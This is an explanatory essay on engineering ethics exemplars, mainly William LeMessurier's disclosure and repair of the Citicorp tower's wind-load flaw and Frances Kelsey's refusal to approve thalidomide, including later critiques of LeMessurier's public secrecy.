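# Exemplary engineers who disclosed their own errors or resisted institutional pressure

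## Who counts as an exemplary engineer, and why are they taught?

Teachers of engineering ethics hold up real people, called exemplars, as models of good professional conduct. One is William LeMessurier, an American structural engineer who helped design the 59-storey Citicorp tower in New York. In 1978 he told his insurers, his client and New York officials that the new tower could collapse in a storm. Another is Frances Kelsey, a drug reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In the early 1960s she refused to approve thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects abroad, despite repeated pressure from the company that wanted to sell it.

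LeMessurier's act was self-disclosure, which means reporting one's own error, or one's own organisation's error, to people whom it could harm or who can act on it. Kelsey's was resistance, which means refusing to approve, sign or continue something unsafe when an employer, a client or an applicant presses for it. Disclosure exposes a person's own fault, often one that nobody else has noticed, so it is easier to keep quiet. People who resist have usually done nothing wrong, but they have to refuse another party's definite demand when it would be easier to agree. An engineer can need to do both at once, for instance when an employer would rather keep the firm's mistake private.

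Kelsey's case stretches the word "unsafe" a little, because resistance also has to include refusing to approve something nobody has shown to be safe. When she first asked for better evidence, she did not necessarily think thalidomide was dangerous, but the company had not proved it safe. WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) describes how the company's representative, Joseph Murray, resented each delay, and how Kelsey held that "the responsibility for releasing a drug is ours, not theirs".

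### What the codes already require

The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) in the United States opens the canons of its code of ethics with the duty to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". Most engineering codes include a similar paramount duty. The NSPE canons also require engineers to act for each employer or client as "faithful agents or trustees", but the word "paramount" means that public safety comes first when it conflicts with a client's schedule or an employer's budget.

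Civil engineers took a long time to adopt that ranking. *Personalizing Engineering Ethics through the Individual Stories of Engineers and People Impacted* (Bielefeldt, 2022) traces the American Society of Civil Engineers' code back to 1914, when it had six articles on how not to behave towards clients and other engineers. The society first recognised service to the public good as the primary responsibility in 1950. It adopted the word "paramount" in 1975–76, when it replaced its code with another body's in full. When LeMessurier found the weakness in his tower, his own branch of engineering had placed the public above the client in those words for only two or three years. The 2020 version goes further and puts clients and employers fourth, behind society, the environment and the profession.

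The rest of the NSPE code, as revised in July 2019, gives instructions for applying the ranking, and those on resistance are fairly detailed. Engineers may approve only documents that conform to applicable standards. If a client or employer insists on a nonconforming plan, engineers must refuse to sign it, notify the proper authorities and withdraw from the project. If someone overrules their judgment in circumstances that endanger life or property, engineers must notify the employer or client and "such other authority as may be appropriate".

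One short clause covers self-disclosure: engineers "shall acknowledge their errors" and shall not distort or alter the facts. It does not specify to whom or how soon, so an engineer could perhaps comply by telling only a business partner. The requirement to tell the people at risk, or someone who can protect them, has to come from the paramount duty.

How firmly these obligations bind an engineer depends partly on licensing. State boards can take away an engineer's licence for unethical behaviour, but Bielefeldt notes that individual licences are common only in a few disciplines, including civil engineering. Many engineers in industry are exempt from licensing, and critics suspect that the exemption encourages them to put loyalty to their employer above the public.

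### Duty, and what lies beyond it

Codes set a minimum standard, and people differ in how far above it they aim. The philosopher Michael Pritchard, who did much to bring exemplars into engineering courses, describes a range of attitudes to responsibility. *Engineering Ethics: Concepts and Cases*, a textbook he wrote with the philosopher Charles Harris and others, presents this range in its third chapter, *Responsibility in Engineering* (Cengage, 2019). At the bottom is the engineer who does only enough to stay out of trouble and keep the job, which already falls short of what the NSPE code demands. Higher up is the legal standard of care, the quality of service that normally competent practitioners ordinarily provide at the same time, in the same locality and under the same circumstances. At the top is good conduct that no rule requires, which philosophers call supererogatory, or beyond duty.

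The Cengage chapter gives clear examples of the top end. Carl Clark, a pioneer of the air bag, worked unpaid after retirement, trying to develop wearable air bags to protect elderly people from broken hips. The statistician Michael Stoline passed up better-paid consulting to help analyse whether residents could safely return to Love Canal, a neighbourhood near Buffalo that the authorities had evacuated because of toxic waste. Such people may well think they ought to do the work, but it would be odd for anyone else to tell them so.

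That last remark can serve as a test, and LeMessurier and Kelsey both seem to fail it. People who worked in and around the Citicorp tower could properly have told LeMessurier that he ought to speak up. Kelsey's case is clearer, since the government paid her to judge drug applications. If the code requires engineers to admit errors and refuse unsafe approvals, an exemplar may have done no more than their duty, and it is unclear what there is to admire.

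Whether an engineer's act seems exemplary depends partly on the standard used to judge it. Cleveland State University's *Ethics & Professional Responsibility*, an open textbook, holds that engineers have moral responsibilities beyond what law or common morality requires, and that professional codes do not list all of them. An act can therefore exceed anything a court would have compelled and still be ordinary professional duty. A newspaper reader may think an engineer went beyond duty when another engineer would think they were following the code.

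Admiration also seems to depend on how difficult an act is at least as much as on whether it was optional. On that view, fulfilling a duty can deserve admiration if most people would be tempted to dodge it. People admire a witness who testifies against a violent gang, although a subpoena obliges the witness to appear. The Online Ethics Center's teaching page *William LeMessurier*, subtitled "A Lesson in Professional Behavior", stresses that disclosure could have ended his career.

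If any part of LeMessurier's conduct went beyond duty, it was probably his decision to calculate the effect of quartering winds, rather than his disclosure of the result. Quartering winds strike a corner of a building and so load two faces at once. New York's building code at the time covered only winds that strike a face head-on, and no rule obliged him to do the calculation. According to the Online Ethics Center, whose account later evidence complicates, he did it because quartering winds would make an interesting topic for his class at Harvard. Once he had done it, the paramount duty left him very little choice but to disclose the result.

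This reading fits the general argument of *The Good Engineer* (Harris, 2008) that engineering ethics has relied mainly on negative rules, and that such rules cannot capture some of what makes a good professional. Harris lists sensitivity to risk, awareness of the social context of technology, respect for nature and commitment to the public good. He thinks the language of virtue suits these qualities better because it leaves more room for judgment and for a person's own motives. A code can forbid an engineer to hide a flaw, but it can hardly order anyone to be curious about a wind that the regulations ignore. Showing students an engineer who had that curiosity may be the only practical way to teach it.

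Moral educators give admiration roughly this role. Carter and Claussen (2024), in *Examining the Characteristics and Traits of Young Engineers' Moral Exemplars*, summarise exemplarist virtue theory as the proposal that moral education should be built around admiration for a specific person. They also cite earlier work by Han and colleagues, who found that people are more motivated by exemplars who seem relatable and attainable. If that is right, the puzzle is mostly resolved, because teachers want a person whom students could imitate, and someone who carried out a hard duty is a better model for that than a saint. Whether students do imitate such a person is a separate, empirical question.

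Textbook heroes may not be very relatable, though. Carter and Claussen asked engineering students at three American universities to describe someone of moral character, integrity or social responsibility. Among 112 first-year interviewees, family members made up 39.2% of the people named and historical figures 10.8%. Very few students mentioned colleagues, bosses or other professional contacts at that stage, but these made up 21.9% in a follow-up with 32 of the students in their fourth year. The later sample is small, but students seem to find their models mostly among people they have met, rather than textbook figures such as LeMessurier.

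### From disasters to good examples

Engineering ethics courses did not begin with exemplars. Pritchard entered the field through a two-week workshop in Chicago in 1979, where about a dozen ethics teachers met a similar number of engineers, and then started his own course at Western Michigan University. In *My Academic Engagement With Engineering Ethics*, Pritchard (2024) recalls giving students "a steady diet of famous engineering cases": the Ford Pinto, the Hyatt Regency walkway collapse, Three Mile Island, and the Challenger space shuttle. He later called these "big news, bad news" stories. They were rather depressing and poorly matched to the careers ahead of his students, most of whom would never come near a newsworthy disaster.

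In 1990, Pritchard and James Jaksa, a colleague in communication, applied to the National Science Foundation for money to interview everyday engineers. They turned the interviews into more than 50 fictional cases, published in 1992. The cases moved away from big news stories but still focused on bad news, since nearly all of them involved pressure to do wrong, such as falsifying a report, taking a bribe or cutting corners.

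The exception came in the last interview, at a small Denver firm that made safety belts for window washers on high-rise buildings. The belts easily met the legal standard, but they slowed workers down, so workers tended to take them off when nobody was looking, and some had accidents. The head engineer was therefore spending unpaid evenings and weekends on a belt that would let them move faster without losing protection. Pritchard and Jaksa began to suspect that the word "ethics" in their questions had led engineers to talk about misconduct. They did not formally test this guess, but they went back to the foundation for a second grant and this time asked engineers about good or even exemplary work. The stories of LeMessurier and Fred Cuny, a specialist in disaster relief, were two of the few of this kind that had already made the news.

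Pritchard brought the results together in a 1998 article on professional responsibility. He described the range from staying out of trouble to going beyond duty, argued that certain virtues matter for scientists and engineers, and then gave a broad set of real examples. Successive editions of the textbook moved in the same direction.

Harris's approach changed in a similar way at Texas A&M University. In *Engineering Ethics Education at Texas A&M*, he recalls an early course built on the codes and on what a colleague called "media-splash cases", especially Challenger. He later distinguished preventive ethics, which aims to keep engineers from doing harm, from aspirational ethics, which aims to promote human well-being, and he estimates that about 80% of the NSPE code is preventive. This distinction differs from Pritchard's. LeMessurier and Kelsey are positive cases in Pritchard's sense because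 they behaved well, but Harris's distinction would class their actions as preventive because they prevented harm. Clark's air bags for the elderly seem much closer to Harris's aspirational ethics.

Teachers also needed somewhere to find such stories. The philosopher Caroline Whitbeck founded the Online Ethics Center at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) as a digital library for engineering ethics; according to UVA Engineering, it became part of the National Academy of Engineering's ethics centre in 2007 and now has its home at the University of Virginia. One of its collections bears the title "Engineers and Scientists Behaving Well". Five people associated with the site recur in teaching materials, and a module from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong recommends all five as "concrete models of outstanding moral careers":

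- Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who argued against launching Challenger in 1986.
- Rachel Carson, who spent seventeen years at the US Fish and Wildlife Service. Online Ethics Center's *Rachel Carson* presents her book *Silent Spring* as the cause of a major shift in public awareness of pesticides.
- Fred Cuny, the relief specialist.
- Inez Austin, who worked at the Hanford nuclear site. Online Ethics Center's *Inez Austin* (2006) relates how she refused to sanction a procedure that she believed to be unsafe.
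- William LeMessurier.

LeMessurier is the only one of the five whom teachers present for reporting a mistake in his own work. Boisjoly and Austin resisted institutional pressure. Carson warned the public about a danger that other people had created, and Cuny is known for relief work, so neither fits self-disclosure or resistance well. Much of what students learn about self-disclosure therefore comes from a single story, which LeMessurier himself helped to spread. Hoke (2012) points out that he and Boisjoly both later told their stories to students and colleagues to teach ethics. LeMessurier spoke at MIT in November 1995, six months after *The New Yorker* had made the Citicorp affair widely known.

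Engineering ethics teaching has only partly turned to positive examples, though new ones continue to appear. Bielefeldt, who teaches with the Online Ethics Center's pages on LeMessurier, Cuny and Austin, judges that most engineering ethics, at least in civil engineering, still relies on examples of unethical conduct. National Academies' *Online Ethics Center* (2023) reports that the center's director, Rosalyn Berne, has been interviewing engineers who raised concerns with their institutions and saw improvements, and has built a short course from the interviews.

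### Why a physician appears in engineering courses

Kelsey was not an engineer. The National Women's Hall of Fame's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* describes her as a physician and pharmacologist. Pritchard still included the thalidomide story among his examples in 1998, and the center's collection includes Carson, so engineering teachers have not used only engineers as examples.

Students can learn from Kelsey's professional behaviour without knowing pharmacology, which is a better reason to include her than loose habits of selection. Geraghty (2001), in *Frances Oldham Kelsey*, praises that behaviour and observes that she saved lives without discovering a cure, devising an operation or inventing a device. An applicant wanted her signature, and she declined because the evidence was inadequate. An engineer whose client wants a seal on a substandard drawing is in a similar position. Some engineers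 are in a position even closer to hers. Kim and Kerr, in *Chemical Engineers' Experiences of Ethics in the Health Products Industry*, study people who trained as engineers and work on health products.

Kelsey's situation only partly resembles an engineer's. Murray worked for the applicant and had no power to dismiss her, whereas an engineer inside a company often has to refuse their own employer. Kelsey also held a public office that existed to check applications, and few engineers have anything like it. The difference in field is another obstacle. Harris was frustrated that some students, especially in computer science, saw no relevance to themselves in a case about a civil engineer, even when it involved an issue they could easily face, such as a conflict of interest. A drug reviewer's work is even further from theirs, so a teacher who uses Kelsey has to explain which parts of her position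 an engineer would share.

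## What did William LeMessurier find at Citicorp Center, and what did he do?

This section follows *The Fifty-Nine-Story Crisis* (Morgenstern, 1995), a *New Yorker* article based on what LeMessurier told the journalist Joe Morgenstern about the Citicorp repair, and adds technical detail from other sources. Morgenstern also drew on other participants and on a confidential thirty-page report in which LeMessurier had set out the mistakes. People have since disputed parts of the account, including whether the wind that alarmed LeMessurier was the most dangerous one.

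### The tower

In the early 1970s the bank that became Citicorp wanted a whole block opposite its Lexington Avenue headquarters for a new tower. St Peter's Lutheran Church owned one corner of the block and agreed to sell if the bank would build it a new, free-standing church on the same corner. According to Vardaro's *LeMessurier Stands Tall*, a case study for architects, no column of the tower could pass through the church.

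The architect, Hugh Stubbins, and LeMessurier therefore raised the tower on four columns about 114 feet high, one under the middle of each side, leaving the corners to extend 72 feet beyond them. A fifth support stands in the centre, which the Landmarks Preservation Commission's *Citicorp Center (now 601 Lexington Avenue) including Saint Peter's Church* (2016) describes as a massive octagonal elevator core.

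The weight near the corners now had to travel sideways to reach a column. LeMessurier solved this with steel chevrons behind the aluminium and glass, an idea he first sketched on a napkin in a Greek restaurant. Each face has a stack of six V-shaped braces, each eight storeys high, with the point of the V at the middle of the face. Across the four faces, there are eight diagonals in each tier and 48 in all. *Wind Effects on a Tall Building with Square Cross-Section* (Park, Duthinh and colleagues, 2019), which models a very similar building, explains that the chevrons and mid-face columns carry half the tower's weight and resist all of the wind's tendency to tip it over. The core carries the remaining weight. The frame needed only 25,000 tons of steel, compared with 60,000 for the Empire State Building.

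A light tower sways more than a heavy one. Henige, in *William J. LeMessurier*, a memorial tribute for the National Academy of Engineering, reports that wind tunnel tests predicted movements on the upper floors about 60% above the accepted limit for comfort. The acceleration of the floors is inversely proportional to the square root of mass times stiffness times damping, so to remove the excess LeMessurier had to multiply one of the three by about 2.6 (1.6 squared). Adding that much mass or stiffness would have cost far too much, so he increased the damping with a 400-ton concrete block at the top of the building, set on a film of oil between large springs.

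This device is a tuned mass damper. The tower takes 6.7 seconds to sway back and forth once, according to Penn State's *Citicorp Center*. The engineers tuned the block to the same period so that it would move out of step with the building and absorb its energy. Henige credits it with cutting the accelerations by 38%, almost exactly what the comfort limit required. LeMessurier intended it for the tenants' comfort, not as a safety device, and it needed electricity to pump the oil.

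LeMessurier specified full-penetration welds to join the pieces of each diagonal, which make a joint as strong as the steel on either side. Bethlehem Steel, which built the frame, thought this was stronger than necessary and proposed bolts instead, offering the bank a credit that Vardaro puts at $250,000. LeMessurier's New York office accepted on 1 August 1974. He told Morgenstern that he heard of the change only in May 1978, although ENR's *Author Details Citicorp Tower Design Error and the Race to Fix It* cites a member of a partner firm who held LeMessurier's own firm responsible for it. The news did not worry him at first, since bolts were normal practice.

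### Why the joints were in danger

In June 1978 a student in New Jersey, whose identity later proved hard to establish, telephoned LeMessurier and said that a professor thought the tower's columns were in the wrong place. LeMessurier explained about the church and said that columns at mid-face were in the best position to resist quartering winds. He seems to have been right, because Henige also reports that such winds did not increase the forces in the columns. LeMessurier then calculated how the same winds would affect the diagonals, with his Harvard class in mind.

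A wind that strikes at 45 degrees pushes along each axis of the building with about 0.71 of its full force, the cosine of 45 degrees. Because the chevrons connect the four faces, a push along either axis puts force into all eight diagonals of a tier. The forces from the two pushes add in four of the diagonals and cancel in the other four. The first four therefore carry 0.71 + 0.71, or about 1.41 times the force they would carry in a head-on wind of the same strength. This 41% increase matches Henige's figure and the 40% in Morgenstern.

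In his 1995 talk at MIT, LeMessurier gave a more dramatic version, in which the force doubled in half of the diagonals and vanished in the rest. According to Duthinh in *Modern reassessment of the Citicorp building design wind loads*, he seems to have reached this result by adding the full head-on load on two neighbouring faces, 1 + 1 rather than 0.71 + 0.71. Duthinh also objects that the loads on two faces do not peak at the same time.

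Even so, a 40% increase did not threaten the diagonals themselves, because LeMessurier had sized them to keep the building stiff and they had strength to spare. The joints had much less spare strength because of the way wind and gravity combine.

Wind tends to pull some of the joints apart, while the building's weight presses them together. The bolts in each joint have to hold only the difference. If a head-on wind produces a tension of 100 units in a diagonal and gravity produces a compression of 75, the bolts have to hold 25. A quartering wind raises the tension to 140. The building's weight is unchanged, so the compression stays at 75 and the bolts have to hold 65, an increase of 160%.

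Morgenstern gives the same two percentages, 40% for the diagonals and 160% for the bolts, without the intermediate figures. They are consistent only if gravity cancels three-quarters of the head-on wind tension, as in this example. If it cancelled half, the load on the bolts would rise from 50 to 90, or by 80%. The more of the wind tension gravity cancels, the larger the percentage increase, so a single figure for the whole building is a simplification.

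On 24 July LeMessurier flew to New York to find out whether his team had allowed for quartering winds when they approved the bolts. They had considered only head-on winds. They had made a second mistake, which alone would have left the joints too weak. The American Institute of Steel Construction's rules for joints in columns let an engineer subtract only three-quarters of the gravity load from the wind load, as a margin of safety. The team had classed the diagonals as parts of a truss, to which this rule did not apply, and had subtracted the full gravity load.

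Vardaro gives an example in kips, a unit of a thousand pounds of force. With a wind tension of 2,000 kips and a gravity load of 1,600, the team's method leaves 400 for the joint to hold, which requires four bolts at 100 kips each. The stricter rule subtracts only 1,200 and leaves 800, which requires eight. Vardaro's example does not include the quartering wind, which would raise the tension by 40% to 2,800. The rule still subtracts 1,200, so the two mistakes together leave the joint with four bolts when it needs sixteen. Each mistake looked fairly small in an office where engineers did not expect modern skyscrapers to collapse.

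### A sixteen-year storm

LeMessurier still did not know how strong a storm would break a joint. On 26 July he flew to London, Ontario, to see Alan Davenport, who directed a wind tunnel laboratory at the University of Western Ontario and had tested models of the tower during its design. LeMessurier asked Davenport and his deputy to check the new calculations against the old test data, and not to go easy on him. They told him that 40% was correct in theory but the real increase could be higher, because a storm would also make the building vibrate. Penn State puts the possible increase at 60%. Davenport's team then calculated the wind force on each structural member, with the damper running and without it.

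On 28 July, LeMessurier took these numbers to his summer house on an island in Sebago Lake, Maine, and went through them joint by joint. The weakest joint was on the 30th floor, according to Morgenstern, though Penn State puts it on the 13th. If it failed, the whole building would collapse. Using New York weather records, he estimated that a storm strong enough to break it would occur once every sixteen years on average.

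This average is the storm's return period. It meant that the tower had a 1 in 16 chance of meeting such a storm in any year, including 1978, not that it was safe for sixteen years. If each year's weather is independent of the last, the chance of getting through ten years without one is (15/16)^10, or about 52%, so an unrepaired tower would have had about a 48% chance of meeting a fatal storm within a decade.

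The sixteen-year figure applies when the damper is not working, as would happen if the storm cut off the electricity. With the damper running, LeMessurier calculated a return period of 55 years, or about a 17% chance over ten years. ASCE's *An inside look resolving the danger surrounding NYC's Citicorp Tower* (2025), a review of a recent book on the affair, gives a similar yearly chance of 1 in 50 with the damper.

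The actual yearly chance of collapse lay between the two figures and depended on what fraction of severe storms would knock out the power. If half did, the chance would have been about 1 in 25. Nobody knew the fraction, but even 1 in 55 was far too high for an occupied skyscraper, so LeMessurier did not need a more exact answer before he acted.

### Telling the people who could act

On the island LeMessurier considered keeping silent, since only Davenport understood the full implications and would not reveal them on his own. LeMessurier told Morgenstern that he also thought of suicide, and rejected it. Disclosure would probably bring bankruptcy, lawsuits and professional disgrace, but silence meant gambling with other people's lives. He recalled feeling almost grateful that such a clear danger left him "no choice to make". He came back from the weekend with a plan for the repair.

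On Monday 31 July, before contacting Citicorp or the people in danger, LeMessurier tried to call Stubbins, who was travelling, and then had lunch with Stubbins's lawyer, Carl Sapers. Sapers advised him to consult his liability insurers before he told Citicorp anything. The insurers referred him to their lawyers in New York and warned him not to discuss the matter with anyone else. If he had taken that warning as a reason to wait, the disclosure could easily have stalled.

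LeMessurier met the lawyers at nine the next morning. He later said they wanted to know whether he was "nutty". They also asked what wind speed would bring the building down, but he would not name one because the danger also depended on the wind's direction and duration. (Vardaro nevertheless gives the critical wind as 70 miles per hour.) The lawyers sent for an engineer they trusted, Leslie Robertson, who had worked on the structure of the World Trade Center and had studied the aftermath of several kinds of disaster. Robertson listened and told them that if LeMessurier was right, they had a very serious problem.

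The two engineers disagreed about the damper. LeMessurier thought the building was safe to occupy in all but the most violent weather, as long as emergency generators kept the damper running. Robertson agreed that it should be kept running but refused to count it as protection, because nobody had proved its value as a safety device. In effect, LeMessurier was willing to plan around the 55-year figure, while Robertson used the sixteen-year one. Robertson's more cautious choice led him to press for evacuation plans, a subject LeMessurier had dreaded.

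Everyone at the meeting agreed that the bank had to know. LeMessurier flew to Boston that evening and told Stubbins, and on Wednesday 2 August the two of them went to New York to tell Citicorp. They could not reach the chairman, Walter Wriston, or the president, but they got half an hour with John Reed, an executive vice-president with an engineering background who had taken part in the tower's construction. LeMessurier described the defect, explained how to repair it and guessed that the work would cost a million dollars. Reed thanked them politely but revealed little of what he thought.

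A few hours later Reed came to LeMessurier's office with Wriston, who offered his support and began making notes for a press release. LeMessurier's office arranged the emergency generators the same day, five days after he had left for the island.

### The repair

On Thursday 3 August LeMessurier, Robertson and two Citicorp vice-presidents met on the tower's 30th floor. LeMessurier proposed welding two-inch-thick steel plates over more than 200 bolted joints. The chevrons stood inside the outer wall, where welders could reach them, because Stubbins had rejected LeMessurier's wish to display them on the outside. After workmen opened a wall on an empty floor, the engineers compared a real joint with the drawings and decided the plan would work. Karl Koch Erecting, the contractor Robertson had recommended, already had enough steel plate.

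Other precautions followed within days:

- The damper's manufacturer sent a technician to New York and agreed to provide support around the clock.
- A California firm fixed strain gauges to parts of the frame, with telephone lines that carried the readings to Robertson's office.
- Robertson hired two independent forecasters to predict the wind four times a day. Hurricanes would give some warning, and he worried more about a sudden tornado.

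On Friday Robertson told the bank's representatives that they needed a plan to evacuate the tower and a large area around it. They met the Red Cross the following Monday, and the police and the mayor's emergency office later joined the planning. If forecasters warned of high winds, the city would clear the neighbourhood and the Red Cross would mobilise 1,200 to 2,000 workers to feed and shelter people. Vardaro describes a zone with a ten-block radius and a Red Cross estimate that a collapse could kill 200,000 people.

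The welding also needed the approval of the city's Department of Buildings. On Tuesday 8 August LeMessurier met the acting building commissioner and nine other senior officials for more than an hour. He explained the effect of quartering winds, his own office's failure to notice it, and the repair. The officials praised his candour. Arthur Nusbaum, the contractor's project manager, thought the meeting went well because LeMessurier had begun by admitting that he had caused the problem. "If you're gonna kill a guy like LeMessurier," Nusbaum asked Morgenstern, "why should anybody ever talk?" The city had too few certified welders for the repair, so the officials let a trusted steel inspector test and certify new ones immediately.

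By then LeMessurier had told everyone who could help fix the building. The tenants and neighbours had heard only the bank's assurance, issued the same day, that there was no danger. A newspaper strike soon ended most of the questions.

The welders began almost at once and worked seven nights a week. Carpenters arrived at 5 p.m. to build plywood enclosures around the joints and take down the wallboard. Welding ran from 8 p.m. to 4 a.m., with the fire alarms switched off, and then labourers cleaned up before the first office staff came in. Citicorp had wanted work to continue during the day as well, but Nusbaum refused because he feared smoke would cause a panic.

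LeMessurier decided the order of the work, constantly recalculating which joint was now the weakest so that each night's welding would lengthen the return period as much as possible. Robertson meanwhile insisted on checking the rest of the structure, which LeMessurier found harrowing. Robertson had suspected the floors, but they turned out to be sound. He also had extra bracing installed above the 14th floor in case the columns were slightly out of plumb.

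Before dawn on Friday 1 September, forecasters reported that Hurricane Ella was off Cape Hatteras and heading for New York. The emergency group gathered in Robertson's office at half past six. LeMessurier could tell the bank that the most critical joints were finished and that the tower, with its damper running, would now withstand a 200-year storm. A month of welding had cut the yearly risk of collapse with the damper running from 1 in 55 to 1 in 200. The hurricane turned out to sea a few hours later, so the repair was not tested.

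The weather watch ended on 13 September, and Robertson recommended dropping the evacuation plans the same day. The welders finished in October. LeMessurier's final estimate was that it would take a 700-year storm to bring down the repaired building, even without any help from the damper. The chance of a storm strong enough to do so within ten years had fallen from 48% to about 1.4%.

### The settlement and his reputation

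Citicorp had kept its lawyers in the background during the summer. On 13 September it notified LeMessurier and Stubbins that it would seek to recover its costs. LeMessurier said the bank estimated these at $4.3 million, while Nusbaum recalled that the structural repairs alone had cost $8 million. Citicorp never published a figure. LeMessurier offered the $2 million that his insurer had agreed to pay. After a second meeting the bank accepted the offer, asked Stubbins's firm for nothing and did not sue.

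LeMessurier expected his insurance premium to go up. According to the Online Ethics Center, his secretary persuaded the insurers that he had prevented one of the worst disasters in the history of their business, and they lowered the premium.

Morgenstern concluded that the affair enhanced LeMessurier's reputation. This seems to be true among the people who knew what had happened. His public honours are weaker evidence, because most of the profession did not learn of the affair until 1995. The National Academy of Engineering elected him in 1978, before he found the flaw, and the American Society of Civil Engineers made him an honorary member in 1989. But the society gave him its President's Medal in 1996, after the story became public.

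LeMessurier had begun telling the story to his Harvard students a few years before Morgenstern published it. He taught them that a licence brings an obligation to society as well as to the client, and that the most wonderful part of the story was that "when I did it nothing bad happened". Robertson, who had been his sternest critic that summer, admired him for being so forthcoming. He told Morgenstern he had "some skepticism" about engineers' claims that any of them would have done the same.

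## Does the Citicorp story hold up?

Teachers took up LeMessurier's story soon after Morgenstern published it. In 2002 the architecture professor Eugene Kremer, in *(Re)examining the Citicorp Case*, listed seven websites, books and professional publications that praised LeMessurier's conduct, and wondered why nobody had re-evaluated it. Some of Kremer's objections rest on facts in Morgenstern's article, so any reader could have raised them in 1995. Others came from LeMessurier's former colleagues. In 2019 a group of wind engineers raised a more basic doubt about whether the tower was ever in the danger LeMessurier described.

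### What the public heard in August 1978

On 8 August 1978, the day LeMessurier explained the flaw to city officials, Citicorp issued a press release about the welding. Henry DeFord, the senior vice-president in charge of the bank's buildings, told the *Wall Street Journal* that engineers had assured the bank there was no danger. He told the *Daily News* that the tower could already withstand a hundred-year wind, but LeMessurier's figures were a 16-year wind without the damper and a 55-year wind with it. Blaise Parascandola, the acting building commissioner, told the same paper that the extra steel would guard against improbable winds of up to 150 miles an hour. Kremer points out that the highest wind on record in Manhattan was 113 miles an hour.

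LeMessurier joined in, and on 17 August the trade magazine *Engineering News-Record* reported his view that the tower had well over the support it needed. He had also supplied the half-truth behind the press release, which was that some new data pointed to slightly higher winds. The Online Ethics Center tells students that this explanation was "true to some extent". That description is generous, because the explanation left out the reason for the repair.

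In his 1995 talk at MIT, LeMessurier argued that "white lies at this point are entirely moral", because they spared people needless terror. That autumn, he gave *Engineering News-Record* a less public-spirited reason for not having revealed all his concerns: "I wasn't ready yet."

The NSPE's Board of Ethical Review considered a nearly identical scenario in Case 98-9, *Duty To Report Unsafe Conditions/ Client Request For Secrecy*. Engineer A finds an omission in his calculations that could bring down an occupied building in severe but not unusual winds. He tells the client and the architect, designs a repair and goes along with their wish for secrecy. Engineer B, the city engineer, worries about the office workers' right to know but also keeps quiet. The board called Engineer A's prompt report and repair "ethical and commendable", but found that both engineers acted unethically by keeping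 the danger secret. It accepted avoiding panic as a legitimate aim, but did not think this justified leaving thousands of people uninformed for months with only an untested evacuation plan to protect them.

The board had to weigh confidentiality against safety. The NSPE code forbids engineers to reveal a client's affairs without consent, except where the law or the code itself requires it. In an earlier case, an engineer had not reported electrical and mechanical defects in an apartment building because his agreement with the owner made his findings confidential. The board had decided that public safety came first, and it applied the same principle to Engineer A. It said he should have told his client that he would inform the authorities himself unless the client immediately made and carried out a plan to inform them, using a public relations firm to help prevent panic. The city engineer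 might already count as an authority, but the board thought a danger on this scale obliged both engineers to press for public notification.

The engineers in the board's scenario only stay silent, but in the real events LeMessurier and the acting commissioner gave the press false reassurance, and the NSPE code has a separate canon that requires truthful public statements. However, LeMessurier had told ten senior city officials, and the police and the Red Cross also knew. Public bodies with the power to warn people chose not to, so it would be unfair to blame him alone for the secrecy.

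Vardaro defends LeMessurier partly on the grounds that the officials knew, a detailed evacuation plan existed, and an announcement might have caused a dangerous panic. He also suggests that LeMessurier's duty to Citicorp as a faithful agent might have overridden any obligation to say more. That argument is weak, because the code ranks the public above the client and the board had rejected the same reasoning.

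The evacuation plan is a better defence. The structural engineer Donald Friedman, interviewed for The B1M's *The Secret Race to Save a New York Skyscraper From Collapse*, says the building department saw no need to clear the area unless a direct hit was coming, and hurricanes give a few days' notice. However, Robertson's main worry was a sudden tornado, which would have given very little notice. People in the tower also couldn't decide for themselves whether to take the risk. Spread evenly over the year, a 1-in-16 risk is about 1 in 190 per month, and late summer is worse than average. Many office workers would have wanted to know that, and some would have stayed at home.

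The American Society of Civil Engineers took a kinder view. In July 2007, shortly after LeMessurier's death, Hoke, the society's general counsel, judged his conduct under its code. She concluded that the first canon, on public safety, obliged him to remove the threat and that he had done so. She also quoted the sixth canon, whose guidelines forbid dishonest professional practices, but did not discuss the press statements. Her column was a tribute, so I would not read much into the omission, and it does not amount to a finding that the secrecy was acceptable.

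### What his colleagues remembered

LeMessurier said he learned about the bolts in May 1978 and about the effect of quartering winds a month later. Two senior men at his firm disagreed. Robert McNamara, who managed the project from the Cambridge office, told Kremer that LeMessurier had studied quartering winds early in the design and concluded that head-on winds were the more severe case. Stanley Goldstein, the partner in charge in New York, said that engineers always considered quartering winds for tall buildings. He said the Citicorp frame looked so simple that everyone assumed it was safe in quartering winds once it could resist head-on ones.

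Kremer adds that until late 1968 the city's code required frames to resist wind "from any direction". The code that replaced it dropped those words, but he argues that an engineer designing such an unconventional frame should have gone beyond the minimum.

McNamara also remembered bringing the proposal for bolts to LeMessurier. By his account, they discussed it and calculated how much the stretching of the bolts would add to the tower's movement. The Cambridge office then approved the idea, and the New York office approved the details.

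McNamara and Goldstein were recalling events from at least two decades earlier, and Goldstein had reason to resent a story that put the fault in his office. McNamara's memory is harder to dismiss because it makes him one of the people who approved the change. LeMessurier was also inconsistent about the wind. *This New York skyscraper had a 1-in-16 chance of collapse*, a 2025 CNN article by Holland, reports that he claimed to have considered diagonal winds.

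If McNamara is right, LeMessurier was rechecking his own earlier conclusion in 1978. His calculation then looks more like overdue diligence than curiosity about a wind that the rules did not cover, and it no longer counts as the part of his conduct that went beyond duty. He would also have been more personally responsible for the error than he admitted. He did tell the city that his own firm was at fault, but that confession would have been incomplete.

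Michael Greenburg, a lawyer, had better records to work from when he wrote *The Great Miscalculation* (2025). Marani (2025) reports in *‘The Great Miscalculation’ Offers a Riveting Account of a Would-Be Crisis* that Greenburg found LeMessurier's main file on the crisis in an archive at Harvard, labeled Project SERENE for "Special Engineering Review for Events No One Envisioned". Morgenstern also gave him his interview notes. The reviewer for ENR (formerly *Engineering News-Record*) thinks the book takes away some of LeMessurier's credit but not all of it. The reviewer notes that LeMessurier helped hide the nature of the repairs from the magazine and the public, and that he confessed only to supervising his staff too loosely. Greenburg told The B1M that LeMessurier deserves the praise he has received.

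LeMessurier had a habit of exaggerating an already strong story, which is a reason to treat his own statements with some care. According to Holland's article, he wrote in a later analysis of the crisis that the unrepaired tower had a "100% probability" of total collapse by the end of the century. His own figures imply a lower, though still intolerable, risk. Over the 22 years from 1978 to 2000, a yearly risk of 1 in 16 adds up to about 76%, and a risk of 1 in 55 to about 33%.

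### Seventeen years of silence

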